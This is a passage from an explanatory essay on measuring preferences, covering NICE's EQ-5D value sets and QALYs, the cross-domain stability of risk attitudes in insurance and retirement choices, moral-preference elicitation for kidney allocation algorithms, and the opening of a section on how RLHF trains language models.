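The same model estimates values for the roughly 3,000 states that nobody valued. It starts from the value of full health and subtracts an amount for each problem based on its severity. Under the additive assumption, severe pain lowers the value by the same amount whether or not the person can walk. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) notes that critics have questioned whether researchers have done enough to justify and check this kind of extrapolation.

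The worst state, with the most severe problems in all five areas, gets −0.567. An earlier study, *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017), used interviews with 996 people in England to value the same 3,125 states and gave the worst one −0.285. It combined time trade-offs with pairwise comparisons and used a different statistical model. A review for the British government criticised some of the interviews and the handling of inconsistent answers, though researchers still dispute the criticisms. NICE never adopted the values.

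Cheng and colleagues applied both value sets to the same 7,169 people in a national health survey. The averages were almost identical, at 0.891 with the new values and 0.885 with the older ones. But among people who described their health as very bad, the averages were 0.243 and 0.313, mostly because the two sets differ in the values they assign to pain. The method seems to affect how bad the worst conditions look, even in a domain with clear descriptions and a natural unit. We have no outside standard for judging which figure is closer to the truth.

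Public values may also have changed. Anxiety, depression and trouble with usual activities lower the new values by more, relative to other problems, than they did in NICE's previous value set, from the 1990s. NICE argues that the population, medicine and awareness of health have changed since then. But the older study used a different interview method and a questionnaire with only three severity levels per problem, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from a change in what people value.

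NICE uses these numbers to calculate quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, by multiplying the time a patient spends in a state by the value of that state. Suppose a treatment raises a patient's health from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years. It provides 5 × 0.2 = 1 QALY, and if it costs an extra £30,000, the cost per QALY is £30,000. If a new value set gives the untreated condition 0.7 instead of 0.6, the same treatment provides only half a QALY, and the cost per QALY doubles to £60,000. But a treatment that keeps the patient alive for five extra years in the untreated condition now provides 3.5 QALYs instead of 3, so it looks like better value.

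Something like this happened when NICE changed value sets. People in the national survey averaged 0.891 with the new values, but would have averaged 0.833 under NICE's previous method. NICE examined 39 past decisions and found that cancer medicines became more cost-effective with the new values, while medicines for other conditions became less cost-effective if they improved quality of life without extending it. Nevega Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), who carried out the analysis, describe the effects as potentially "very substantial" in *Switching from EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*. NICE accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out. The drug industry's trade body found a similar pattern across 71 appraisals. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written on the trade body's behalf, warns that patients could lose access to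 some medicines.

Even a perfect value set would cover only health, so NICE needs a separate figure for what a QALY is worth in money. NICE (2026) uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The 1,200 interviews provide no evidence about whether this threshold is too high or too low, because participants considered giving up years of life but never money.

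## Real choices compared across domains

People can tell a surveyor they would pay $80 to save some birds without having to pay it, but when they buy insurance or invest for retirement, they put their own money at stake and have no interviewer to impress. Employers and insurers often have records of several such choices by the same person, so an analyst can check whether people who are cautious about one kind of loss are also cautious about others.

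But the analyst no longer controls the question and can't state the odds as a survey designer can. An insurer's records don't include what its customers thought the odds were. Suppose a household agrees to pay $60 more a year to lower its home insurance deductible (the part of a claim it has to pay itself) from $500 to $250, but refuses the same offer on its car insurance. Its chance of making a claim in a given year is 5% for the home and 10% for the car, so the lower deductible saves an average of $12.50 a year on the home and $25 on the car.

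If the household knows these odds, no single utility function for money can explain both choices, because a lower deductible is worth more when claims are more likely. But the household may think it has a 25% chance of a burglary or burst pipe each year. The lower home deductible would then seem to save an average of $62.50 a year, so even someone who didn't mind risk would pay $60 for it. An analyst who assumed accurate beliefs would mistake the household's overestimate of the odds for a particular aversion to losing money on the home.

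### Car and home insurance

Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, tested whether one level of risk aversion could explain a household's choices of deductible for both car and home insurance. Given the prices and the household's claim rate, each choice makes sense only for a range of risk aversion. If the household has a single utility function, at least one level of risk aversion must fall within the ranges for all its choices.

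A study of home and car insurance choices rejected the hypothesis that households have stable risk preferences. Many households seemed more risk averse when insuring their homes than when insuring their cars, and the result held under several alternative models. However, the main model also assumed that households maximise expected utility and know their true claim rates. The rejection shows that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but it could be the assumption that households know their claim rates rather than the assumption that their preferences are stable.

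In *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016) assumed that each household's risk preferences were the same across three kinds of insurance. They allowed for departures from expected utility and worked out which preferences could explain each household's choices. Combining several choices narrows the range of possible preferences, but the result is only reliable if the household's preferences are in fact the same across all three kinds.

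### Six decisions at one company

Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, studied a wider range of decisions by 12,752 American employees of the aluminium company Alcoa. The employees chose health, prescription drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance, and decided how to invest their retirement contributions. In 2004 Alcoa replaced its health, drug and dental options and changed its disability prices, so employees made most of their insurance decisions afresh.

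Within each domain, the options differed almost entirely in how much financial risk the employee took. For families, the riskiest health plan had a $3,000 deductible and the safest had none. Neither gave access to better doctors, so an employee's feelings about a particular hospital couldn't affect the comparison. For retirement, the measure of caution was the share of contributions that went into the two lowest-risk funds.

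Einav and colleagues ranked employees from least to most risk averse in each domain and compared the rankings. They did this instead of measuring exactly how risk averse each person was, because that would have required different assumptions for dental insurance, disability insurance and investments in shares. A correlation of 1 between two domains would mean that employees were in the same order in both, and a correlation of 0 would mean that knowing one ranking didn't help to predict the other.

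| Pair of decisions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability insurance | 0.59 |
| Health and drug insurance | 0.40 |
| Health and dental insurance | 0.24 |
| Health and short-term disability insurance | 0.23 |
| Health insurance and retirement investment | 0.06 |

The average correlation over all fifteen pairs was 0.19. Some of this could come from health rather than caution, because people who expect to be ill have reason to buy more of several kinds of insurance. The researchers adjusted for predicted medical costs and for the claims employees later made, and the correlations between insurance choices fell only slightly. The adjustment left no detectable link between retirement investments and either kind of disability insurance.

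Although these correlations look small, an employee's other five decisions explained 23% of the variation in health insurance choices, compared with 4% for demographic characteristics such as age, sex and pay. Even without drug insurance, the closest domain, the other decisions explained 8%. For retirement investments, demographics explained more of the variation (4.3%) than insurance choices did (0.4%).

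Inattention to retirement portfolios can't explain much of the weak link between employees' health insurance and investment choices. Even among employees who had adjusted their portfolios during the year, the correlation was only about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Older, better-paid and longer-serving employees also showed stronger links than their colleagues, perhaps because they apply one attitude to risk more consistently or because they make fewer mistakes.

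### How many employees fit one utility function

To estimate how many employees could have a single attitude to risk, Einav and colleagues also looked for overlapping ranges of risk aversion. If someone's health plan implies a level between 1 and 3, and their dental plan a level between 2 and 5, any level from 2 to 3 explains both. In their model, an employee chooses the option with the highest average value of

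u(w − λ × c − p),

where w is wealth, p is the price of the cover and c is the cost the employee might have to pay out of pocket. The number λ can differ between domains but is the same for all employees. A λ of 0.5 means that people act as if these costs were half their real size, perhaps because they underestimate their chance of falling ill.

The researchers searched for the values of λ that made the most employees consistent. With those values, one level of risk aversion could explain choices across all six domains for about 30% of employees. With λ fixed at 1 everywhere, the figure was below 10%. Letting λ differ from 1 only for retirement raised it to 28%, so almost all of the improvement came from treating investment differently from insurance.

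The best-fitting λ was about 0.5 for health and drugs, 0.4 for disability and 1.5 for dental care. Employees may have been too optimistic about illness and too pessimistic about dental problems, or the way Alcoa presented the options may have influenced them. The estimates fit either explanation, because λ includes the effect of anything that shifts everyone's choices in a domain.

In some ways, the 30% overstates how consistent employees were. Employees who always chose the safest option count as consistent whatever λ is, because a sufficiently risk-averse person would do the same. They made up 5% of the sample across all six decisions, and 26% across the five insurance decisions, where 38% counted as consistent in total. Most of the insurance decisions also had only two or three options, so the ranges were wide and could overlap by chance.

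In other ways the estimate is too strict. The model assumes that everyone in a group faces the same risks, but an employee who knows they have bad teeth may buy the best dental plan without being cautious. A person with one utility function for total wealth might also look inconsistent if they bought extra disability insurance because they had chosen a risky health plan. But most people seem to bracket narrowly in the laboratory, and people who do so wouldn't coordinate their choices like this.

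Even perfect consistency would have shown only that employees treated financial risk the same way in each domain. All six decisions exchanged money for money, so they provide no evidence about how much anyone values health compared with wealth.

### What a weak correlation means

Rankings of people by their choices in two domains can be almost unrelated even when each person has a single attitude to risk. Suppose 100 employees differ only in how cautious they are. Dental cover is so cheap that all but the least cautious employee buy it, and disability cover is so expensive that only the most cautious employee does. The correlation between the two choices is about 0.01, although each person's level of caution fully determines both.

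Choices within one domain can also be weakly related over time. When Alcoa changed its health plans, the correlation between an employee's health insurance choices in 2003 and 2004 was only 0.20, about the same as between health and short-term disability insurance in a single year. From 2004 to 2005, when employees could keep the same plan, the correlation was at least 0.85. Einav and colleagues attribute the higher figure to inertia, so it largely reflects employees' reluctance to make a new choice and is poor evidence of stable values.

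Measurements of risk attitudes outside insurance are noisy too. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 579,114 people on 358 measures of willingness to take risks. It estimated each measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. Reliability averaged 0.61 for people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, 0.60 for their reports of how often they did things like drinking, and only 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

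If the errors in two measures are independent, the correlation an analyst observes is

true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

Two lottery tasks with reliabilities of 0.25 would correlate at only 0.25 even if they measured exactly the same attitude. Bagaïni and colleagues found low agreement between measures and questioned whether they all capture the same thing. Noise could explain some of that disagreement, particularly for lottery tasks and for reports of unethical behaviour, which had a reliability of only 0.18.

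### Predicting behaviour from measured preferences

Researchers can also measure someone's attitude to risk directly and compare it with their choices. Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond money*, found that a general attitude to risk influenced people's answers about several economic and non-economic domains. This general attitude was a better predictor than specifically financial attitudes of how much people would give up to avoid risk in a financial task. If people's values were entirely separate in each domain, questions about other parts of life shouldn't have helped predict their financial choices.

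Hypothetical answers can be more useful than choices with money at stake. Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020), in *How people know their risk preference*, note that answers to survey questions about risk-taking have proved more stable than choices in laboratory lotteries, and better at predicting the risks people really take across domains. A person answering such a question can draw on years of memories, while a lottery task records a few minutes of decisions about small sums.

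Schneider and Sutter (2026) suggest in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* that reducing the utility function to a single number for risk aversion is another reason lotteries often predict badly. They measured more of the function's shape in 658 young people at four German schools. Each participant first chose between a sure 70 taler (an experimental currency) and an even chance of 0 or 140. The computer then raised or lowered the sure sum to find the amount at which the participant was indifferent. If that amount was 50 taler, its utility was halfway between the utilities of 0 and 140. They used five more gambles to estimate the rest of the curve.

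Schneider and Sutter used the curve to calculate risk aversion and prudence, which is a preference for facing unavoidable risks when one is better off. For example, someone might have an even chance of ending up with $100 or $200, and have to bet $50 on a coin flip in one of these two cases. A prudent person would rather bet when they have $200. Two people can be equally risk averse on average but differ in prudence if one person's aversion to risk falls faster as they become richer.

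Prudence was related to the participants' health-related behaviour and financial decisions, but risk aversion was not. The link with prudence was especially strong for addictive behaviour such as excessive smartphone use. Answers to a standard survey question about willingness to take risks also predicted behaviour, because they were correlated with prudence as well as with risk aversion.

Choices about pocket money can carry information about behaviour in quite different domains, provided the analyst measures the right feature of the curve. This evidence is weaker than the insurance records in one respect, because participants reported their own behaviour. The correlation also doesn't prove that one utility function governs choices about both money and smartphones, since a habit of thinking ahead could influence both.

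None of these studies measured generosity or fairness, so they don't show whether a person's concern for others carries over from one domain to another.

### One utility function or several

People may have a single attitude to risk but choose differently across domains because their beliefs and the descriptions of the choices differ. Alternatively, their attitude may depend partly on the domain, so that someone can mind a risk to their home more than an equal financial risk to their car. The insurance choices at Alcoa fit the first explanation fairly well, because people who were more cautious than others in one kind of insurance tended to be more cautious in other kinds too, even after adjusting for their medical risks. The retirement investments fit it only if beliefs about shares, or the long wait until retirement, almost completely hide the single attitude.

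An analyst who only wants to predict choices can partly ignore the dispute. Einav and colleagues advise taking estimates from similar contexts, which makes sense under either reading. But someone advising a household needs to know whether it overinsures its home because it overestimates the risk of burglary or because it minds losses at home more than other losses.

To get better data on beliefs, researchers could ask people how likely they think a claim is, then use those answers to recalculate each person's risk aversion. If the ranges for car and home insurance then overlapped, the apparent difference in values would have come from people's beliefs about how likely a claim is.

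Comparisons should also involve similar sums, because people may treat small and large losses differently even within one domain, as Rabin's theorem illustrates. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' choices across three kinds of property insurance and two kinds of liability insurance. Households' ranking by caution was stable across contexts with similar stakes, but not across those with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit didn't seem to explain this. At Alcoa, however, the six decisions involved broadly comparable sums, so size alone probably doesn't explain why the investment decision was so different.

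In *Pure Risk*, Dillenberger and Lu (2026) propose a way to separate attitudes to risk from the value of the outcomes. In their example, a traveller finds a holiday in Rome exactly as good as $3,000, New York as good as $2,950 and Barcelona as good as $2,800. The traveller values an even chance of $3,000 or $2,800 at its average, $2,900. Under expected utility theory, an even chance of Rome or Barcelona must also be worth $2,900, so the traveller should prefer a certain trip to New York. A traveller who prefers the gamble tolerates more risk with cities than with money, even though the prizes are equally good.

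Their model represents this by bending the utility scale within a domain. Put Barcelona at 0 and Rome at 1, which places New York at 0.75. If the traveller judges gambles between cities by the fourth power of utility, the even chance is worth

(0.5 × 0⁴ + 0.5 × 1⁴)^(1/4) ≈ 0.84,

or about $2,968, which beats New York. The same traveller might treat mountain holidays exactly like money, so an analyst who drew the boundary between money and holidays would have put it in the wrong place. Dillenberger and Lu prove that, outside some special cases, choices between gambles with at most three prizes can reveal which outcomes a person groups together. An estimate of risk aversion from health insurance would then carry over to investments only if the relevant outcomes belonged to the same group.

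An experimenter could apply this idea to Alcoa's employees by asking what fall in their savings would be just as bad as a $1,000 dental bill. If an employee says $900, the experimenter would then ask them to compare a 50% chance of the bill with a 50% chance of losing the $900. Because the odds are stated, the employee's beliefs about their own teeth don't matter, and expected utility implies that the two gambles are equally bad. Repeating the questions would show how much of any difference was noise. Asking for valuations might also help, since O'Donoghue and colleagues found that valuations gave more precise measurements than choices if preferences were stable.

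A consistent difference between the gambles could still be due to wording, because Dillenberger and Lu's model does not explain why someone groups outcomes as they do. To test this, the experimenter could describe the savings gamble in the language of an insurance policy, with the same sums and odds. If the difference disappeared, the description would be the more likely cause. If it persisted across several descriptions, that would be much better evidence that the employee's attitude to risk depends on what they stand to lose.

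## Studies of moral choices meant to guide automated decisions

A program that decides which patient gets a donated kidney has to weigh patients' interests against each other, and its designers need to know how people think it should do that. Researchers usually show people pairs of cases, ask which should have priority, and fit a weight to each feature that differs between the cases.

In the simplest version, a patient's score is a weighted sum such as

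score = 0.1 × years of life gained + 0.5 × number of dependents.

With these weights, one dependent counts as much as five years of life. Researchers often estimate such weights with the Bradley-Terry model.

A widely cited example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* describes a typical question, in which a car's brakes have failed and it must kill either its passengers or a group of pedestrians. The groups differed in size, age, sex, social status and other features, such as whether the pedestrians were obeying the law. According to *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, 1.3 million people from 233 countries and territories took part. Each person saw only 13 dilemmas, which is too few to estimate one person's weights for so many features precisely, so the data are better suited to estimating averages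 across people.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, put people's answers into a working algorithm. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with other patients. The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes a kidney policy should consider. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of their comparisons. A healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank won 56%, and a 30-year-old who had five drinks a day and skin cancer in remission won 43.5%.

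Freedman and colleagues used the resulting weights only to break ties between plans that provided the maximum number of transplants. In their simulations, the weights affected the results mainly through the order in which they ranked patients. This restriction was sensible because comparisons between single patients can't show whether one patient should ever outrank two. Suppose the fitted scores are 3 for one patient and 1 for each of two others, so the first patient outranks the pair by 3 to 2. Adding 10 to every score fits the answers equally well, but the pair then outranks the first patient by 22 to 13.

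### The same patients on different days

Most surveys of this kind question each person once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people about the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 30 people in one study and 82 in another. They shuffled the order of the patients and features to make repeated cases harder to recognise. Individuals in the larger study gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about a case. When a case divided the participants, individuals departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time. Misclicks probably explain little of this inconsistency, because participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

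Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test with many more people. Participants judged imaginary patients who differed in eight respects:

- number of child dependents
- years of life they would gain from the transplant
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity
- hours they could work each week afterwards
- years on the waiting list
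- chance that their body would reject the kidney

Each session had 60 comparisons, including six cases that appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 did so in all five. Consecutive sessions were about two days apart on average.

In one of the repeated cases, patient A was obese and had no dependents, but did not drink and had no criminal record. Patient B was of normal weight and had three dependents, but had one drink a day and had committed two serious crimes. The two were otherwise alike.

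On average, people departed from their own majority answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent on the two cases in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Someone who picked patient A eight times out of ten would have departed from their majority answer 20% of the time. That figure understates the problem for a designer who surveys people only once, because two answers drawn at random from those ten would disagree 36% of the time. Someone who flipped a coin for all ten answers would depart from their majority answer about 38% of the time on average, so participants were much more consistent than chance even on the hardest cases.

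Answers changed more often when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, and when the person seemed to use more features. Taking longer to decide was also linked to changed answers, but more weakly. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. However, noise could explain the first pattern, because random errors change more answers when two options are close in value, even if the person's values stay the same.

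Unstable answers were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues grouped participants by how stable their answers and their fitted weights were. Prediction error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both, depending on the prediction method. Some of this gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, a program that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time. The gap was smallest for GPT-2, a language model that the researchers had trained on all participants' answers. But GPT-2 made more errors in every group than models trained on one person's answers, which suggests that people's priorities differ too much for a single set of weights to describe them all.

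### Telling a change of mind from noise

Suppose two participants each judge the same case ten times and pick each patient five times. One picks A five times and then B five times, while the other switches back and forth. They are equally unstable by the measure above, but the one who switched once has probably changed their mind. If the order of the answers were random, a single switch would happen once in 126 times.

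The kidney data give some evidence of real change in people's values. Keswani and colleagues fitted separate weights to each session and found that the predictions from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart. The correlation was only −0.12, but simple random error would not depend on the gap between sessions. Among people who were unstable in both respects, models trained on one session also predicted later answers less well as time passed, in three tests out of four. These results are better evidence of change than the movement of the weights themselves, because sixty noisy answers give imprecise estimates of eight weights, which would move from session to session even if the person's values stayed the same.

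Even when the way someone chooses has clearly changed, a designer has to decide which answers to follow. The participants with the most stable answers relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. Two explanations predict the same choices. The participants may have been getting tired and ignoring information they would normally consider, in which case the early answers are the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them in an unfamiliar situation, in which case the later answers are better.

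Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. But self-reports need checking too, because people with stable answers tended to say that more features mattered to them than seemed to affect their choices.

### Consistent judgements about a war

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) found strong evidence that many people trade one moral value against another coherently, at least over a period of fifteen minutes. The kidney studies might suggest that people have no coherent way of making these trade-offs.

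They asked 1,745 American adults to imagine that country A is certain to win a war against country B. If A uses only conventional weapons, many soldiers will die but almost no civilians. Bombing civilians would make B surrender sooner, which would save more soldiers' lives than it cost in civilians. Participants chose the outcome that felt morally right to them. In one scenario, where bombing saved two soldiers for each civilian killed, they had four options:

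| Civilians spared | Soldiers saved |
|---|---|
| 3 million | 0 |
| 2 million | 2 million |
| 1 million | 4 million |
| 0 | 6 million |

Each participant judged 21 scenarios with different numbers under each of two descriptions of the war. In the baseline description, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Under at least one description, 71% of participants chose a compromise that spared some civilians and saved some soldiers.

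Guzmán and colleagues then looked for contradictions between each person's choices. Suppose someone chooses the last option in the table, which saves 6 million soldiers and no civilians, over the option that spares 1 million civilians and saves 4 million soldiers. They must think their choice is at least as good as that option, and therefore better than sparing 1 million civilians and saving only 3 million soldiers. In another scenario, the same person can either spare 1 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers, or save 7 million soldiers and no civilians. If they spare the civilians, they rank that outcome at least as high as saving 7 million soldiers, and therefore above saving 6 million. This contradicts their first choice, so no utility function in which more survivors are always better can explain both.

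The 21 scenarios allow up to 152 such contradictions, counting those that involve longer chains of choices. These are the results for the baseline description:

| Group | No contradictions | Median number |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who chose compromises | 59% | 0 |
| Simulated people who choose at random | About 0% | 61 |
| Simulated people who respond to the numbers as participants did on average, but otherwise choose at random | About 0% | 45 |

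The second row is the most informative, because people who always spare every civilian, or always save every soldier, can't contradict themselves.

Guzmán and colleagues infer that an intuitive mental system weighs the competing values and picks the best available outcome. They argue that conscious reasoning couldn't keep so many choices consistent, and that fixed rules couldn't produce consistent compromises. The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene has a rival theory, which attributes moral dilemmas to a conflict between emotion and reasoning. He replied that his theory also allows for compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that his theory still doesn't explain why the compromises are consistent.

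A simple rule can produce consistent compromises. Someone who always spares half the civilians will never contradict themselves, because that choice always maximizes the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. So passing the test doesn't prove that a person weighed anything. But participants on average didn't follow this rule, since they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

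The average choices closely fitted a utility function that is roughly

√(a × civilians spared) + √((1 − a) × soldiers saved),

where a is the weight on civilians. It was 0.61 in the baseline description, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. If bombing saves two soldiers for each civilian killed, these weights imply saving about 56% of the soldiers in the baseline, a third of them if they volunteered, and two thirds if the civilians supported the war. The exchange rate between the two kinds of lives therefore depends on something other than how many people die. An analyst who had studied only conscripts would have made poor predictions about a war between volunteers.

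People can be consistent within a session like this and still give different answers a few days later. Guzmán and colleagues propose that the mind builds a utility function for each situation and discards it afterwards. They support this with the finding that most people who changed their choices between the two descriptions were consistent within each one.

The same process could explain the kidney results. Suppose that someone treats each dependent as worth four years of life on Monday and six on Thursday. One patient would gain ten more years from a transplant than the other, who has two more dependents. The person would choose the first patient on Monday, when two dependents are worth eight years, and the second on Thursday, when they are worth twelve. The person's answers within each day fit a single utility function, but that function changes between the two days.

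No one in the war study came back for a second session, so this explanation goes beyond the study's evidence. The tasks also differ, since participants in the war study balanced two quantities and usually had intermediate options, while kidney participants weighed eight features and had to pick one patient. A direct test would compare how often people change their answers within a session and between sessions. If temporary utility functions are the main cause, most changes should occur between sessions.

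### Priorities that concern the whole rule

Some moral priorities concern the overall pattern of decisions rather than individual cases. For example, someone may want a kidney program to give every region a fair share of transplants over the year, a goal that no single allocation can satisfy or violate. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that pairwise comparisons can completely fail to reveal such priorities.

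Here is a version of their example. A program has two kidneys to allocate between two districts. A respondent cares mainly that each district gets one, and cares slightly about helping their home district. We can give equality a weight of 0.9 and the home district a weight of 0.1:

| First kidney | Second kidney | Equality | Home district | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
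| Home | Other | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Other | Home | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Other | Other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst asks which district should get the first kidney. The respondent's answer depends on which district gets the second. If the survey doesn't include this information, they might treat both possibilities as equally likely. Giving the first kidney to the home district is then worth (0.10 + 0.95)/2 = 0.525, and giving it to the other district is worth (0.95 + 0)/2 = 0.475. The respondent therefore chooses the home district for the first kidney and, by the same reasoning, for the second.

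The analyst concludes that the respondent wants both kidneys to go to the home district. That rule gives the respondent a utility of 0.10, when they could have had 0.95. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because a person who cared only about their home district would give the same answers. The respondent's concern for equality shrinks the gap between the two options, which makes the answers noisier, but in a Bradley-Terry model this looks the same as less careful answering.

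Flanigan and Si prove that this result holds however the respondent combines the possibilities, as long as they treat them all alike. Answers can also mislead when the respondent has only a slight preference. Someone who wants 55% of kidneys to go to their home district may choose that district in every comparison, and the fitted rule will then give it 100% of the kidneys.

Real respondents might remember favouring the home district in the last question and choose the other district this time to even things out. Their answers would then depend on the order of the questions, and an analyst could misread a steady concern for fairness as instability. Flanigan and Si suggest that priorities of this kind may explain some of the inconsistency in comparison data.

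This is a failure of separability, where the domain is a single allocation and the outside circumstances are all the other allocations. An analyst could avoid it in this example by asking people to compare complete rules, such as "both kidneys go to your district" and "each district gets one". With thousands of patients, though, nobody could describe each rule in full, so the analyst would have to summarise its effects and decide which ones to mention.

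### Letting people say they can't decide

Most of these surveys force respondents to pick one of the two patients. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which people worked through three comparisons between kidney patients. One participant had to choose between giving 10 more years of life to a patient with a dependent and giving 20 to a patient without dependents, and said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". Flanigan and Si examined 20 of these interviews and found signs of indecision in 18, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort about choosing.

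People choosing between two patients may be undecided because neither has a strong claim or because both do. Flanigan and Si's model distinguishes these cases by adding up the considerations for each patient separately. A respondent is indifferent if the totals are 0.05 and 0, and torn if they are 0.50 and 0.45. A standard model uses only the difference, which is 0.05 in both cases.

To measure the harm forced choices can do, Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people who gave different weights to five features. When undecided, they picked a patient in one of three ways that the learning program's model did not include. The program then used its estimated weights to choose among five candidates. The table first shows the utility lost through its choices as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, then the loss from its worst possible mistake as a share of the largest possible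 gap.

| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| By flipping a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| By their most important feature that clearly favoured one patient | 1.1% | 17% |
| By picking the patient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The program usually chose well even when its weights were wrong, because most choices among five candidates aren't close. But a system that makes thousands of decisions will eventually have to choose among unusual combinations of patients, and its errors in those cases could be much more serious.

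Allowing people to say "I can't decide" helped in the simulations, both by avoiding arbitrary answers and by revealing how people weigh one factor against another. If someone is torn between ten more years of life for one patient and two more dependents for the other, the two must matter about equally to them, so each dependent is worth roughly five years. Choosing a patient would have shown only which side they valued more. Indecision therefore provides some of the precision of a matching question without asking anyone to name a number.

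When the artificial people were moderately indecisive, a program that used these answers lost an average of 0.03% of the available utility after 25 questions. A program that received only forced choices lost 1.2%, even though those choices exactly matched its assumptions. A third program, which discarded the questions people couldn't answer, lost 1.8%. Asking people whether they were indifferent or torn made almost no further difference.

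The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some random error. Real respondents might say they are undecided to avoid thinking about a painful choice, and an analyst who took this to mean that the two patients were evenly matched would estimate the wrong weights. The program also chose its questions to get a useful mix of decisive and undecided answers, so the gains could be smaller in an ordinary survey. Forced choices did better when indecision was extremely common.

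Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Gets the Kidney?* that language models are much less likely than people to report indecision about which patient should get a kidney. The models they tested, older ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rarely used options such as flipping a coin. In a separate test with forced choices, people's answers went against the majority 17% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets disagreement among many people against repeated answers from one model. Still, a designer who replaced survey participants with a model would lose most of the evidence about which cases are difficult. Training the models on a small number of human decisions made them express more indecision, but their pattern of uncertainty still didn't match people's.

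### When the next question depends on earlier answers

Researchers can shorten a survey by using active learning, in which a program picks the most informative next question given the answers so far. If someone's answers show that they value a dependent at between three and eight years of life, the program might ask about five years and skip questions whose answers it can predict. Flanigan and Si's simulations used this method.

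Active learning builds on earlier answers, which may be out of date. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues simulated people whose values changed partway through a survey of up to 50 questions, then compared two active learning methods with asking questions at random. With five features, the better method usually recovered from the change and overtook random questioning within about 20 questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because their early questions had been used to estimate values that the person no longer held.

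The better method's advantage also depended on the source of noise. It remained when artificial people had fixed weights and made errors only in comparing the final scores, but mostly disappeared when their weights varied from question to question. If people rebuild their moral utility functions from time to time, varying weights may be the more realistic source of noise.

Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the program assumed the wrong kind of utility function. This happened when people used if-then rules, when the importance of one feature depended on several others, or when people considered information that the program didn't have.

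Some participants use rules that a weighted sum can't represent. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) reports that some people care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. Others count how many features favour each patient and ignore the size of the differences. Under the first rule, a patient with one dependent has an advantage over a patient with none, but a patient with four has no advantage over a patient with one. A weighted sum has to give every additional dependent the same value, so it will be wrong about at least one of these comparisons.

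Cousins and colleagues instead use a two-stage model that first transforms each feature, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some", and then combines the results. On kidney decisions, it predicted people's choices as well as or better than earlier models. It also produces rules that participants can read and object to if they don't recognise them as their own. But a better description of how people choose could still preserve a shortcut that they would reject on reflection. Someone who considered only whether a patient had dependents, and not how many, to save effort in a survey might not want a hospital to do the same.

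## AI systems that learn from what people say they prefer

A kidney program ranks patients who differ in a short list of features, but a chatbot has to answer questions about anything, and nobody can list in advance what makes an answer good. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the chatbot on those choices. They call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

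### How comparisons train a language model

Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text, and they have usually trained it further on examples of good answers. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman note in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) that this person is usually a paid contractor following a company's instructions.

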